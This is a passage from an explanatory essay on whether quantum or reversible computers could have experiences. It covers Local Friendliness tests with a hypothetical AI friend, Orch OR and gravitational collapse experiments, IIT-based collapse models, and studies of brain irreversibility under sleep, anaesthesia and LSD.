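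*Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers* (2024) moved the test to quantum processors and claimed the first violations with friends larger than one photonic qubit. Wiseman and colleagues suggest a logical qubit as a further milestone. Eric Cavalcanti, one of those colleagues, told FQXi in *Schrödinger’s A.I. Could Test the Foundations of Reality* that a few hundred sufficiently reliable qubits could run very simple programs as friends, with rudimentary abilities of an observer such as measuring another quantum system and processing the result.

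Quall-E itself is far beyond this. Wiseman and colleagues assume that a human-level AI needs 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second and as many bits of memory. Making one second of its thinking reversible, without using uncomputation to save space, takes about 10¹⁹ gates and leaves a bit of rubbish for nearly every one. They arrive at these rough upper bounds:

| Requirement | Estimate |
|---|---|
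| Logical qubits | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Successive layers of logical gates | 10¹⁴ |
| Tolerable error rate per logical qubit and step | about 10⁻³⁵ |
| Time for one logical Toffoli gate | 189 microseconds |
| Time for one second of human thought | almost 600 years |

If each logical qubit requires about a thousand physical qubits, the machine would need about 3 × 10²² physical qubits, compared with the 101 used on Google's Willow chip.

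The slowness is a problem because people might not accept a friend who takes centuries to answer. Bob must also be so far away that no signal could pass between him and Quall-E while it thinks. If the thought takes a second, he must be roughly a light-second away, which is most of the distance to the Moon.

Closing the gap requires a speed-up of about ten billion times. Wiseman and colleagues think faster hardware and better error correction could plausibly contribute a factor of a million, and the structure of the AI program another ten thousand. If 10¹² operations per second were enough, as they estimate for GPT-3 generating text at human speed, the time would fall by another factor of a thousand. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem*, from October 2026, still describes the experiment as science fiction for the foreseeable future.

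The existing results don't bear on experience, because almost nobody had attributed experience to the friends. If a photon's path observes nothing, its outcome c never existed and the violation is unsurprising. IIT gives no reason to think the path does observe anything. In the theory's classical analysis, system φ is zero if the polarisation sets the path once and the path doesn't act back on it. A persistent feedback loop that took in the qubit's value could have a positive φ with far fewer parts than Quall-E, so IIT's supporters might regard a much smaller experiment as relevant. They would first need a quantum version of system φ, which the theory still lacks.

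Even an experiment with Quall-E would not settle whether it has experiences. Collapse theorists who deny Friendliness, Everettians who deny Ego Absolutism and Bohmians who deny Local Agency all expect S to exceed 2. A value above 2 would show that the four metaphysical assumptions cannot all be true, but it would not show which of these three groups was right about whether Quall-E had been thinking.

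## Superposed experiences and theories of collapse

The theorem about Quall-E does not rule out Penrose's theory or theories in which consciousness causes collapse. In both, collapse matters to whether a quantum computer can think. A more recent proposal does not rely on collapse and holds that experience occurs at the moment a superposition forms. These three approaches give incompatible answers for a perfectly isolated computer, and part of their disagreement is about physics that laboratory experiments can test.

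### Experience at gravitational collapse

Mass curves spacetime, so an object in a superposition of two places puts spacetime into a superposition of two shapes. Penrose argues that such a superposition is unstable and collapses by itself, without an observer, after a time of roughly

τ ≈ ħ/E,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. The more mass the two alternatives place differently, the larger E is and the sooner the superposition ends.

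In *Consciousness in the universe*, Hameroff and Penrose (2014) use this rule as the basis for a theory of consciousness called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, suggested that the relevant superpositions form in microtubules, the protein tubes inside nerve cells. Each protein in a tube can be in one of two electrical states or in both at once. The superposition grows until it reaches the threshold and collapses, and the collapse is a moment of awareness or choice. Hameroff estimates around 40 such moments per second, according to *Neuronal Microtubules and Radiofrequency Waves* (2026).

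That rate allows 25 milliseconds for each superposition, so

E ≈ ħ/τ = 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ / 0.025 ≈ 4 × 10⁻³³ joules.

A single proton displaced by about its own width r has an E of roughly Gm²/r, or 2 × 10⁻⁴⁹ joules, where G is the gravitational constant and m is the proton's mass. It could therefore stay in superposition for some 18 million years. For collapse to occur within 25 milliseconds, about 2 × 10¹⁶ protons and neutrons, or 40 nanograms of matter, must be in two places at once.

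The two states of a superconducting qubit differ mostly in the motion of electrons, which have very little mass, so the collapse time on any present chip would be far longer than the calculation. Orch OR therefore implies that the computer has no experience while it runs, whatever it is computing. This is the second version of the claim about unitary systems, in which experience depends on collapse.

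A big enough machine might not stay unitary under Penrose's rule. If two alternatives in Quall-E's superposition differed by the displacement of one proton in each of 10²² physical qubits, they would last about 6 × 10⁻⁸ seconds. Reading out a chip of any size also causes collapse under the rule, because amplifying the result moves a lot of mass. According to Closer to Truth's *Penrose-Hameroff's Orchestrated Objective Reduction*, Hameroff accepts that such collapses happen everywhere and bring "proto-conscious" moments. But he thinks rich experience arises only when the collapses are organised, as he supposes they are in microtubules. The collapse caused by a chip's readout would presumably be unorganised.

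### Objections to Orch OR

Penrose's argument for collapse starts with Gödel's proof that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Penrose argues that mathematicians can nevertheless see that such systems are consistent. He concludes that their understanding can't be an algorithm, and that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate. No known physical process meets this requirement, so he looks for one in collapse.

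Aaronson, in *Can computers become conscious?* (2016), replies that he has to guess by trial and error which systems are consistent, and that a program could do the same. He also asks what an uncomputable process would explain. A device that could determine whether any program will halt would be more powerful than any computer, but it seems just as robotic. The second objection is more damaging because it applies even if Penrose is right about mathematicians.

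The biology is also doubtful. Water and ions constantly collide with a microtubule at body temperature, and most physicists expect these collisions to decohere it long before 25 milliseconds. The displaced water would add to E, so by Penrose's rule a collapse would still follow, but it would be random instead of orchestrated. As of 2026, *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* finds no direct evidence of superposition in neural tissue.

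In *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, Neven, Zalcman and colleagues (2024) raise a problem about entanglement. Suppose three widely separated qubits are in the state (|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2, and someone measures one of them, which collapses all three. If only the first qubit measured has an experience, relativity poses a problem, because observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which qubit was measured first. If all three have an experience, someone could send a message faster than light by choosing when to measure.

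The second half of this dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a signal has to make a difference to what the receiver does. In quantum theory, measuring one qubit doesn't change the statistics of anything that can happen at the others, so a distant subject who felt the collapse could not act on the feeling or write it down. The feeling would therefore not be a signal, though this result is strange and would be unwelcome to anyone who wants experience to have effects. The first half of the dilemma applies to collapse theories in general, whether or not they involve consciousness.

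### The search for radiation from collapse

Penrose's formula gives the lifetime of a superposition but doesn't describe how the superposition ends. In 1987 the physicist Lajos Diósi published an equation for a closely related process, in which random noise gradually drives the system towards one alternative. The noise also jostles the particles, which makes the charged ones give off radiation.

In *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (2021), Donadi, Piscicchia, Diósi and colleagues calculated how much radiation to expect and looked for it in the Gran Sasso laboratory, under a mountain in Italy. Their result sets a lower bound on the effective size of the mass in a nucleus, about a thousand times larger than earlier bounds. It rules out the natural version of the model, the one with no adjustable parameter.

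The effective size replaces r in the estimate above. If a proton's mass is treated as spread over the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, E is a hundred thousand times smaller. A collapse within 25 milliseconds then needs about 4 milligrams of displaced matter instead of 40 nanograms. Choosing a larger size can always keep the model consistent with the radiation bound, but it weakens the collapse that the model was meant to provide. *On the effectiveness of the collapse in the Diósi-Penrose model* (2024) examined when the collapse becomes too weak, and found that some macroscopic systems fail to collapse effectively.

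Penrose's supporters can also answer the Gran Sasso result by pointing out that he never committed himself to Diósi's noise. *Spontaneous wave function collapse from non-local gravitational self-energy* (2025) develops a gravitational model of wave function collapse without a universal noise field and argues that the Gran Sasso bound doesn't apply to it. Testing that model would require interference experiments on masses approaching the Planck mass, about 0.02 milligrams. The Majorana Demonstrator and XENONnT detectors have also searched for radiation from collapse. The scope of the Gran Sasso result was still under discussion in October 2026, when *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (2026) appeared.

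The experiments have excluded the simplest equation for gravitational collapse, but not the general idea that gravity causes collapse. They count against Orch OR to the extent that it depends on that equation. Even a clear detection of collapse would not show whether anyone experiences it.

### Integrated information as the cause of collapse

According to Orch OR, collapse produces consciousness. Wigner had suggested the reverse, that consciousness produces collapse, but he gave no rule for which systems are conscious. IIT offers such a rule, and Kremnizer and Ranchin used it in 2015 in a model where a system's likelihood of collapsing into a definite position depends on how much quantum integrated information it has, regardless of what it is experiencing.

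In *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, Chalmers and McQueen wanted collapse to depend on the content of experience as well as on Φ. They give the example of someone in a dark, isolated room with a screen in a superposition of green and blue. The viewer enters a superposition of seeing green and seeing blue. The two experiences may well have the same Φ, so a law that only removed superpositions of different Φ values would leave the viewer in this superposition indefinitely. Chalmers and McQueen's law instead acts on "Q-shapes", which are IIT 3.0's descriptions of what experiences are like, made up of the cause and effect probabilities that each part of the system specifies.

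The simplest such law would forbid superpositions of different Q-shapes. It fails because of the quantum Zeno effect, in which continuous measurement stops a system from changing. A quantum system can get from one definite state to another only by passing through superpositions of the two. Chalmers and McQueen point out that if a brain could never be in a superposition of conscious and unconscious states, nobody could wake up from a nap.

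Chalmers and McQueen therefore let such superpositions form but make them unstable. The physicist Philip Pearle had worked out a suitable process for superpositions of mass, which he compared to gambling. Two players with 60 and 40 dollars bet a dollar at a time on a fair coin until one of them runs out of money. The first player wins 60 per cent of the time. In the same way, the squared amplitudes in a superposition fluctuate until one reaches 1, and each alternative has the same probability of being the outcome as in ordinary quantum theory. In Chalmers and McQueen's version, the superposition collapses faster the more its two Q-shapes differ.

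Both philosophers say they are exploring this theory without endorsing it, and both are quite sympathetic to many-worlds interpretations. The theory doesn't require dualism, because if experience is identical to a physical structure, a law about experience is a law about that structure.

### Schrödinger's dyad

The feedback dyad, run on qubits instead of bits, gives the simplest case. If A starts at 0 and B in an equal superposition, one step later the superposition is in A:

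|0,+⟩ → |+,0⟩ = (|00⟩ + |10⟩)/√2.

McQueen and colleagues call this system Schrödinger's dyad. Its two alternatives have the same Φ but different Q-shapes. To find A's contribution, one keeps A's value and makes B random. The next state is then 01 or 11 with equal probability if A is 1, and 00 or 10 with equal probability if A is 0. B is 0 in both alternatives, so its contribution is the same. A simple measure of the distance between Q-shapes counts the probability distributions that differ. This distance is 2 for the states 00 and 10, and 4 for 00 and 11, which differ in both bits.

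IIT 3.0, as Chalmers and McQueen read it, thus gives the dyad a different experience in each of its four states, and |+,0⟩ is a superposition of two of those states. They reject the idea that a superposition of experiences resembles double vision, since a person with double vision reports seeing two things and a person in such a superposition would not. They consider instead that the subject might have both experiences with nothing it is like to have them together, or that the superposition might be a total experience of an unfamiliar kind, inaccessible to introspection. They also mention that there might be several subjects, but set this aside as extravagant.

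The superposed experience, whatever it is like, shouldn't last. The theory predicts that the dyad collapses into 00 or 10 even if nothing disturbs it, so the dyad no longer evolves unitarily.

Under Orch OR, a large quantum calculation can finish without any conscious experience. On Chalmers and McQueen's theory, a calculation that puts sufficiently different experiences in superposition loses its interference partway through, and the computer gives wrong answers. McQueen and colleagues therefore say the model predicts a breakdown of universal quantum computing. Error correction might not help, because a collapse that selects one experience of the whole machine could amount to a measurement of the logical state, and no code can undo such a measurement.

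The theory excludes a lasting superposition of clearly different experiences, but it doesn't imply that a unitary system must be unconscious. A system in one definite conscious state has no superposition of experiences to collapse. A computer whose hardware has no integrated information can be in any superposition, because none of the alternatives contains an experience.

### Testing the dyad

The test is to prepare the superposition, wait, and check for interference. In 2016, a quantum Fredkin gate, which swaps two qubits or leaves them alone depending on a third, worked as standard theory predicts. Chalmers and McQueen don't count this as a refutation, because the gate lacks two-way feedback and so probably has no Φ. They suggest using pairs of trapped ions instead, whose states laser pulses can exchange without a measurement. They are unsure whether this would satisfy IIT's conditions,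 since the exchange passes through the ions' shared vibration.

They expect experiments to put ever larger systems into superposition, and think it would be "foolhardy" to bet against this. A defender could respond by requiring Φ to exceed some threshold before a system is conscious, by positing a slower collapse, or by giving up IIT. The first two responses are legitimate but make the theory hard to refute, because a defender could adjust the threshold or the rate after each successful experiment. And if collapse were so slow that people often spent long periods in superpositions of different experiences, it would be unclear why anyone should prefer the theory to Everett's.

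The decisive experiment would isolate a human being well enough to test for interference between two experiences. If no interference appeared, and ordinary decoherence couldn't explain why, something about the person would have caused a collapse. A brain simulated on a quantum computer would be easier to isolate, but even if the simulation showed full interference, a biological feature it left out might still cause collapse in real brains.

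### Too many collapse operators

In a 2026 paper, McQueen and colleagues found a difficulty in McQueen's own theory. A standard collapse law contains one or more collapse operators. Each operator assigns a number to every definite state, and a superposition of two states collapses at a rate that depends on the square of the difference between their numbers. If there are several operators, the squared differences are added together. The theory needs superpositions of very different experiences to collapse quickly and superpositions of similar experiences to collapse slowly.

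A single operator can't do this even for the dyad. States that differ in one bit should all be the same distance apart, say a, and states that differ in both bits should be further apart. If 00 is at zero on a number line, 01 and 10 must each be at a or −a. Since they differ in both bits, one must be at a and the other at −a. But 11 must be a distance a from both, which puts it at zero with 00. A superposition of 00 and 11 would therefore never collapse, even though it should collapse fastest.

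A second operator solves the problem for the dyad. If one operator tracks A's bit and the other B's, the four states form a square, with similar experiences along the sides and different ones across the diagonals. (McQueen and colleagues write that the Q-shapes are the corners of a tetrahedron, which would need three operators, but the four matrices they list lie in a plane.)

This solution is tailored to one system. A law of nature would have to cover every system, and the authors argue that it needs a separate operator for each component of a Q-shape. For n units with d possible states each, that can require

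(2ⁿ − 1)(2dⁿ + 1)

operators. There are 2ⁿ − 1 subsystems, and each has a cause and an effect distribution over dⁿ states as well as a φ value. The formula gives 27 operators for the classical dyad, 99 for the dyad in a quantum version, where density matrices replace the distributions, and 385 for three units with three states each.

IIT 4.0 describes an experience by its distinctions and relations, and McQueen and colleagues find that these form the same structure in all four of the dyad's states. The dyad therefore has the same experience whatever its bits' values. This means |+,0⟩ is not a superposition of different experiences, and the collapse theory does not predict that it will collapse. Observing interference in Schrödinger's dyad would refute the fast-collapse theory under their reading of IIT 3.0 but not under IIT 4.0.

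The problem returns in larger systems. Changing one relation changes the experience, so the authors conclude that the law needs an operator for every independent relation. A three-unit system in the IIT 4.0 paper has 60 relations, and a five-unit system has over 13,000.

Any single network of five binary units has only 32 definite states, and 31 operators are enough to reproduce the Euclidean distances between 32 points. Thousands of operators are needed only if one rule must also cover every other way of wiring the units. It is reasonable to want that generality from a fundamental law, and Pearle's theory achieves it more simply because the distribution of mass depends only on what is actually there, whereas IIT's structures also depend on what the system could do.

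McQueen and colleagues dispute the suggestion that the theory is simple and easy to test, but they don't claim to have refuted it. To distinguish collapse caused by consciousness from ordinary decoherence, an experimenter needs to know in advance how the collapse rate should vary with experience. Calculating this may be impractical for a system complicated enough to be interesting.

### Experience when a superposition forms

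In 2021, Neven and colleagues tied experience to decoherence, so on that view an isolated quantum computer would be unconscious. Neven wrote the 2024 paper with a largely different group, including Christof Koch, who had long defended IIT. It moves the conscious moment from the end of a superposition to its beginning. The paper keeps Penrose's idea that consciousness is related to how one classical reality emerges from many, but drops gravity and real collapse.

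On this view, a system only ever experiences definite states. When it enters a superposition, it follows all the alternatives at once, as in Everett's theory, and each path has its own sequence of experiences. A table in the 2024 paper applies the rule to three qubits that all start at 0. Some of its cases are:

| What the qubits do | Experience |
|---|---|
| Stay at 0 | None |
| All become 1 | None |
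| Enter an entangled superposition of 100, 010 and 001 | One of these three values |
| Each enter a separate superposition of 0 and 1 | Three unconnected experiences, each of 0 or 1 |

One proposal is that entanglement unifies an experience and that a quantum version of Φ could measure its content. On this view, a perfectly unitary computer is an excellent candidate for consciousness. A reversible classical circuit such as the dyad is not one as long as it holds definite values, although it is conscious according to IIT 4.0.

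The second row of the table is hard to defend. A control pulse turns a qubit from 0 to 1 gradually, and on the way the qubit passes through superpositions of the two. The same feature of quantum evolution caused the Zeno problem for Chalmers and McQueen. If forming a superposition creates an experience, an ordinary bit flip on a quantum chip should create one too, unless brief superpositions don't count.

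Whether a superposition has formed depends on the basis used to describe the system. The state |0⟩, for example, is an equal superposition of |+⟩ and |−⟩. Neven and colleagues propose either that interactions between subsystems determine the basis or that one should choose the basis with the most integrated information. Decoherence usually singles out a basis through interaction with the surroundings, but a perfectly isolated computer has no such interaction. Its internal interactions would have to determine the basis instead, and these change from gate to gate.

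The proposal is also unclear about uncomputation. Every entry in the table starts from a definite state. When U† turns a superposition back into a definite state, no superposition forms, which suggests that the second half of a think-and-unthink cycle is unconscious. But under the proposal, a system also experiences its transition from one basic state to the next along each path, and the paths of U† contain such transitions too.

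The paper concludes that ordinary computers may never become conscious because their computations are classical. Its own rule doesn't obviously support that, since electrons in a laptop constantly enter superpositions. To exclude the laptop, one must assume either that only superpositions of the bits being computed matter, or that the laptop has only many tiny, disconnected experiences.

### Xenon and a link to the brain

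Neven and colleagues most want to run an experiment that connects a human brain to a quantum processor and entangles the two. If the relevant part of the brain has N basic states and the processor has M, the combined system has N × M. They predict that the person would report richer experiences. A convincing test would need to compare this link with one that carries the same data without entanglement, since any new input might enrich a person's experience.

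Nobody knows how to build such a link or what it should connect to. A preparatory experiment would place a piece of biological material, such as a protein or a nerve cell, between two qubits that have no direct connection. If the qubits became entangled through the material, this would show that it can carry entanglement and needs a quantum description. It would not show that the material carries entanglement in a living brain, or that the entanglement has anything to do with experience.

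The simplest proposed test involves xenon, a chemically almost inert gas that works as an anaesthetic. In 2018 Li and co-workers gave four isotopes of xenon to 80 mice and measured the dose at which half of them no longer righted themselves when turned over. Two of the isotopes have nuclear spin, a quantum property that can be in superposition, and these were about 30 per cent less potent. The mice also received a small amount of another anaesthetic, isoflurane, so the researchers calculated the doses for xenon alone. These were 70 and 72 per cent of an atmosphere for the isotopes without spin, and 99 and 105 per cent for those with it.

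Neven and colleagues suggest that the spins join the brain's superpositions and so partly counteract the anaesthetic. They admit that 20 mice per isotope is a small sample, and plan to repeat the experiment on fruit flies and on brain organoids (small clumps of human nerve tissue grown from stem cells). No results from either experiment seem to have been published by October 2026.

A successful repetition would still be weak evidence for their conjecture. Nuclear spin can affect chemical reactions that involve unpaired electrons, as the authors note, and it might also affect how easily xenon passes through the body's chiral molecules, which come in left- and right-handed forms. A model based on this second effect reproduces the figures for the mice without referring to experience. And an organoid can't report whether it has lost consciousness, so researchers would have to infer that from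 its electrical activity.

The paper also suggests that a system may have some freedom to choose which alternative it experiences next. If the person linked to the processor got pleasant outcomes more often than unpleasant ones, this might be a sign of such a choice. It would also depart from quantum theory's probabilities, which the rest of the proposal leaves unchanged.

### What would separate the three

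| Proposal | A computer that stays perfectly unitary | Sign that the proposal is right about the physics |
|---|---|---|
| Penrose and Hameroff | Has no experience | Interference disappears as the displaced mass grows |
| Chalmers and McQueen | May be conscious, but can't stay for long in a superposition of very different experiences | Interference disappears as the difference between the Q-shapes grows |
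| Neven and colleagues (2024) | Has experiences whenever a superposition forms | None, since standard quantum theory already covers the computer's behaviour |

Mass and integrated information usually increase together as a system grows, but an experimenter can vary them separately. A tiny mirror in a superposition of two positions involves a comparatively large mass and no feedback loop. Dirk Bouwmeester, who co-wrote the 2024 conjecture, has worked towards an experiment of this kind to test Penrose's idea. If the mirror lost its interference faster than known disturbances could explain, and at a rate close to E/ħ, that would favour Penrose. Qubits that act on one another in loops involve almost no displaced mass but could have many different Q-shapes. If they lost their interference while an equal number of qubits without loops did not, that would favour Chalmers and McQueen.

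If both kept their interference at every scale, the result would be consistent with the third proposal, but also with every other theory of consciousness that accepts ordinary quantum mechanics, including those on which the computer experiences nothing. Neven and colleagues would then have to rely entirely on the report of the person at the other end of the link, and no instrument can check the experience that person describes.

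## The human brain awake and unconscious: measured irreversibility

A person can go from conscious to unconscious within a minute and later report roughly when it happened. Since 2020, several research groups have measured how irreversible brain activity is in both states. Most find that signals from a waking brain differ more from their time-reversed copies than signals from a sleeping or anaesthetised brain do, and some call this difference a signature of consciousness. If experience depends on dissipation, these measurements might show it.

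In these studies, irreversibility is a statistical property of a recording. It differs from both the logical irreversibility of an AND gate and the permanent loss of records that Aaronson's condition requires.

### Flow around a cycle

One way to look for a direction in time is to sort a recording into a few states and count the transitions between them. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding the system in state i at one moment and in state j at the next. If every transition happens as often as its opposite, so that Pᵢⱼ = Pⱼᵢ, the system obeys detailed balance. Otherwise there is a net flow between some states. In a steady state such flows must run in loops, or some states would fill up and others empty. Lynn, Cornblath and colleagues (2020), in *Broken detailed balance and entropy production in the human brain*, measure the imbalance with

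S = Σ Pᵢⱼ log₂ (Pᵢⱼ / Pⱼᵢ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of states. They call S the entropy production, but warn that it is an informational quantity and not the physical entropy produced at small scales.

Take three states in a circle. At each step the system moves forwards with probability 0.6, moves backwards with probability 0.2, and otherwise stays where it is. It spends a third of its time in each state, so each forward transition has a joint probability of 0.2 and each backward one about 0.067. The difference, 0.133, is the net flow, which amounts to one full turn every 7.5 steps. The entropy production is

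S = (0.6 − 0.2) × log₂ 3 ≈ 0.63 bits per step.

With equal forward and backward probabilities it would be zero.

Suppose that an observer can't tell the second state from the third. The observer sees a system that enters and leaves the first state equally often, so S is zero. Even a very long record would have the same statistics forwards and backwards, although the system is still cycling. Grouping states can lower S but never raise it, so a value calculated from a coarse recording is a lower bound on the value for the full system.

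S also has little to do with logical reversibility, as some simple systems show.

| System | Logically reversible | S (bits per step) |
|---|---|---|
| Three states, always moving forwards | yes | infinite |
| Feedback dyad | yes | 0 |
| Three states, forwards 0.6 and backwards 0.2 | no | 0.63 |
| Two bits that both take the AND, once settled | no | 0 |
| A fair coin, tossed at every step | no | 0 |

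The first system never makes a backward transition, so the logarithm is infinite, even though each of its states has exactly one predecessor. The dyad's value is zero because the dyad is its own inverse. Lynn and colleagues accept that deterministic systems can break detailed balance trivially, and they intend their method for random systems. A high S in a brain therefore can't show that the brain is doing something a reversible computer couldn't.

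Deco, Sanz Perl and colleagues (2022), in *The INSIDEOUT framework provides precise signatures*, use a second method, which doesn't need discrete states. They correlate one brain region's signal with another's a moment later, then do the same for the reversed recording. They take the difference between the two correlations and combine the differences for all pairs of regions. The combined value is large when some regions consistently lead and others follow.

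Both methods give a recording and its reversed copy the same value. They detect that a signal has a direction in time, but not which one. A simulated brain would therefore score the same while U† undoes its thoughts as while U produces them, so these measures can't show whether it has experiences during the second minute.

### Tasks, sleep and anaesthesia

Lynn and colleagues analysed functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, from 590 healthy adults. They grouped the activity of 100 cortical regions into eight states, the largest number for which every transition occurred at least once in each task. At rest the brain nearly obeyed detailed balance, though S was above the level expected from noise. S was higher than at rest in all seven tasks, and 20 times higher when people made movements on command. It was twice as high in the harder version of a memory task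 as in the easier one, though both required equally frequent responses. The flows vanished when the researchers shuffled the order of the measurements.

Everyone in this study was awake, so S varied twentyfold with no loss of consciousness. Nobody would conclude that a person lying still and thinking has a twentieth of the experience of someone moving on command.

*Non-equilibrium brain dynamics as a signature of consciousness* (Sanz Perl, Bocaccio and colleagues, 2020) compared conscious and unconscious states in monkeys that each had 128 electrodes on the surface of the brain. S was lower in deep sleep than in wakefulness, and lower under propofol, ketamine, and ketamine combined with medetomidine than before the drug or after recovery. It didn't correlate with the strength of the usual brain rhythms, so it was not just an indirect measure of slow waves. The sample was small, with four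 animals for the combined drugs and two for each of the other conditions. The paper is also inconsistent about a second measure, the curl of the flow. The abstract cites the curl as evidence that unconscious brains are closer to equilibrium, but the results section reports a larger curl in most of the unconscious states.

The human part of the study used fMRI recordings from 15 people. These were too short to estimate S directly, so the researchers fitted a computer model of the whole brain to each condition and used it to generate 30,000 samples per region. S fell in the two deeper stages of non-dreaming sleep and under propofol, but not in the lightest stage. This evidence is less direct than it looks, because the team fitted the model to correlations between regions, which are the same in both directions of time, and used a brain-scanning method that can't show which way a nerve fibre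 carries signals. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Kringelbach and colleagues (2025), in *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics*, explain that models built on such data typically fail to capture the irreversibility of the original recordings. Any asymmetry in the generated signals therefore depends heavily on the model's equations.

Results under ketamine are also hard to interpret. Deco and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the earlier one, applied the correlation method to electrode recordings from four monkeys. Irreversibility fell in deep sleep and under every anaesthetic except ketamine. They called the exception a strength of the method, because ketamine can cause vivid hallucinations and out-of-body experiences. But Sanz Perl and colleagues had counted ketamine as a state of unconsciousness, and they took the fall in S under ketamine as a sign that their measure was more general than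 the usual ones. In another study, neural networks learned to tell forward recordings of monkeys' brains from reversed ones, and did worse on recordings made under ketamine than on those made in wakefulness. Monkeys can't report whether they were hallucinating, so researchers can count either result as a success.

Patients with brain injuries show the same tendency. In *The lack of temporal brain dynamics asymmetry*, G-Guzmán, Sanz Perl and colleagues (2023) found less asymmetry in the fMRI signals of patients with disorders of consciousness. *Dynamics of EEG Microstates Change Across the Spectrum of Disorders of Consciousness* reports lower entropy production in the scalp EEG of three groups of patients than in that of healthy people, though a few patients in each group had higher values than the rest.

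*Nonequilibrium brain dynamics elicited as the origin of perturbative complexity* gives effect sizes for models fitted to individual people and scored by the correlation method. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread. The last column converts d into the chance that a random value from the more conscious group exceeds one from the less conscious group, assuming bell-shaped distributions.

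| Comparison | Average irreversibility | Cohen's d | Chance of a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy and minimally conscious | 0.034 and 0.021 | 0.42 | 62% |
| Minimally conscious and unresponsive | 0.021 and 0.014 | 0.41 | 61% |
| Healthy and unresponsive | 0.034 and 0.014 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Awake and in deep sleep | 0.061 and 0.025 | 0.80 | 71% |

A coin toss would give 50 per cent. The percentages are approximate because the real values are skewed. The study's significance tests also look stronger than they should, because each person's model ran ten times and contributed ten values. The tendency is real, but irreversibility alone would be a poor way to decide whether a particular patient is conscious.

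### Low irreversibility in people who are awake

The effect of LSD is the hardest result to reconcile with a simple link between irreversibility and consciousness. Shinozuka, Tewarie and colleagues (2025), in *LSD flattens the hierarchy of directed information flow in fast whole-brain dynamics*, analysed recordings of the brain's magnetic field in 16 healthy volunteers, each given LSD in one session and a placebo in another. LSD lowered irreversibility, even though the volunteers were awake and few people would describe the drug as reducing experience.

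This result is easy to misread because "entropy" can refer to two different quantities. Brain entropy measures how varied and unpredictable a signal is, whereas entropy production measures its asymmetry in time. A fair coin has the highest possible entropy for two outcomes but zero entropy production. According to *The entropic brain today*, brain entropy falls when people lose consciousness and rises under psychedelics. Under LSD the two quantities apparently move in opposite directions, so anyone explaining consciousness by "entropy" has to choose between them.

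*Temporal Irreversibility of Large-Scale Brain Dynamics in Alzheimer’s Disease* found, using both fMRI and scalp electrodes, that Alzheimer's disease also lowers irreversibility. The reduction was associated with cognitive decline in people who were still conscious. Together with the results for tasks, this suggests that the measures reflect how the brain organises its activity, which often changes when people lose consciousness but can also change while they remain conscious.

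Measured irreversibility also depends on the method. *Neural dynamics of semantic control underlying generative storytelling* compared the same people making up creative and ordinary stories. Irreversibility was higher for creative stories when the researchers compared signals 8 to 15 seconds apart (d = 0.50), but there was no significant difference at delays of 1 to 7 seconds. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues note that studies of the same seven tasks disagree on how to rank the tasks by irreversibility. In February 2026, *Entangled criticality and irreversibility in random Markov dynamics* added that irreversibility is hard to separate from criticality, a system's closeness to the boundary between ordered and disordered activity.

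Dreams would be a better test than most of these comparisons. A dreaming person has experiences while largely cut off from the surroundings, so a measure of consciousness should stay high during dreams. Deco and colleagues interpret irreversibility as the degree to which the environment drives the brain, which suggests that irreversibility should fall.

### What a 20-watt brain can pay for

Irreversibility in a recording is easy to confuse with the heat the brain gives off. Shinozuka and colleagues describe entropy production as reflecting energy dissipated in the brain, but Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues hold that irreversibility in large-scale recordings no longer corresponds to heat or energy use, because the recorded variables have no clear thermodynamic meaning.

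The brain uses about 20 watts. At its temperature of 310 K, Landauer's bound is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased, so 20 watts could support at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. That is about seven million erasures for each of the 10¹⁵ operations per second that Wiseman and colleagues assumed for a human-level AI. This is only an upper limit on how many bits the brain erases, and much of its energy goes into pumping ions back across cell membranes.

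Lynn and colleagues found that each physical response added about 0.07 bits of entropy production. At Landauer's rate, this is equivalent to 2 × 10⁻²² joules of heat, which a brain gives off in about 10⁻²³ seconds. The recordings set a lower bound on the brain's dissipation, but it is too weak to be useful.

The brain's 20 watts prove that it dissipates energy, but not that experience requires dissipation, because the brain goes on dissipating when experience stops. If anaesthesia halved the brain's power, the remainder would still be enough for more than 3 × 10²¹ erasures per second. A study of waking and anaesthesia therefore compares two strongly dissipating systems and can't show what would happen without dissipation. It could at most show that consciousness goes with more dissipation, but the studies above didn't measure heat.

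*Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown*, which covers several mammals including humans, uses "energy" in yet another sense, to mean the effort needed, in a mathematical model, to push the brain from one pattern of activity to the next. This energy rises under anaesthesia in almost every case and falls on waking, but the rise doesn't imply that an anaesthetised brain gives off more heat. In humans, macaques and marmosets, individuals with higher values had less integrated information in their fMRI signals.

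Measured asymmetry is different from irreversibility in principle, which means that nothing could undo the process and its effects on the surroundings. Anaesthetised and waking brains both leave records in the air and tissue around them, so these records can't by themselves explain the difference between the two states. Aaronson's condition can accommodate this because it also requires decoherence to play a part in how the system works, but fMRI can't test whether it does. A unitary computer that simulated a brain accurately enough would produce simulated signals with the same asymmetry as the real ones.

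### Energy, metabolism and self-maintenance

Other arguments link consciousness to energy use through what organisms must do to survive. In "Artificial consciousness: a perspective from the free energy principle" (2024), the philosopher Wanja Wiese starts from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which describes anything that keeps itself in existence as if it were predicting its sensory inputs and acting to make those predictions come true. An organism that failed to do this would soon leave the narrow range of temperatures and chemical conditions in which it can live.

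Wiese argues that a conventional computer could simulate the relevant computations without replicating consciousness, because the computer has the wrong causal flow. The parts of an organism act on one another directly, whereas a conventional computer routes the corresponding influences through a processor and a separate memory. IIT denies for a similar reason that such a computer shares the experience of the system it simulates. Wiese allows that machines with a different architecture could be conscious, and his argument from causal flow doesn't require their logic to be irreversible.

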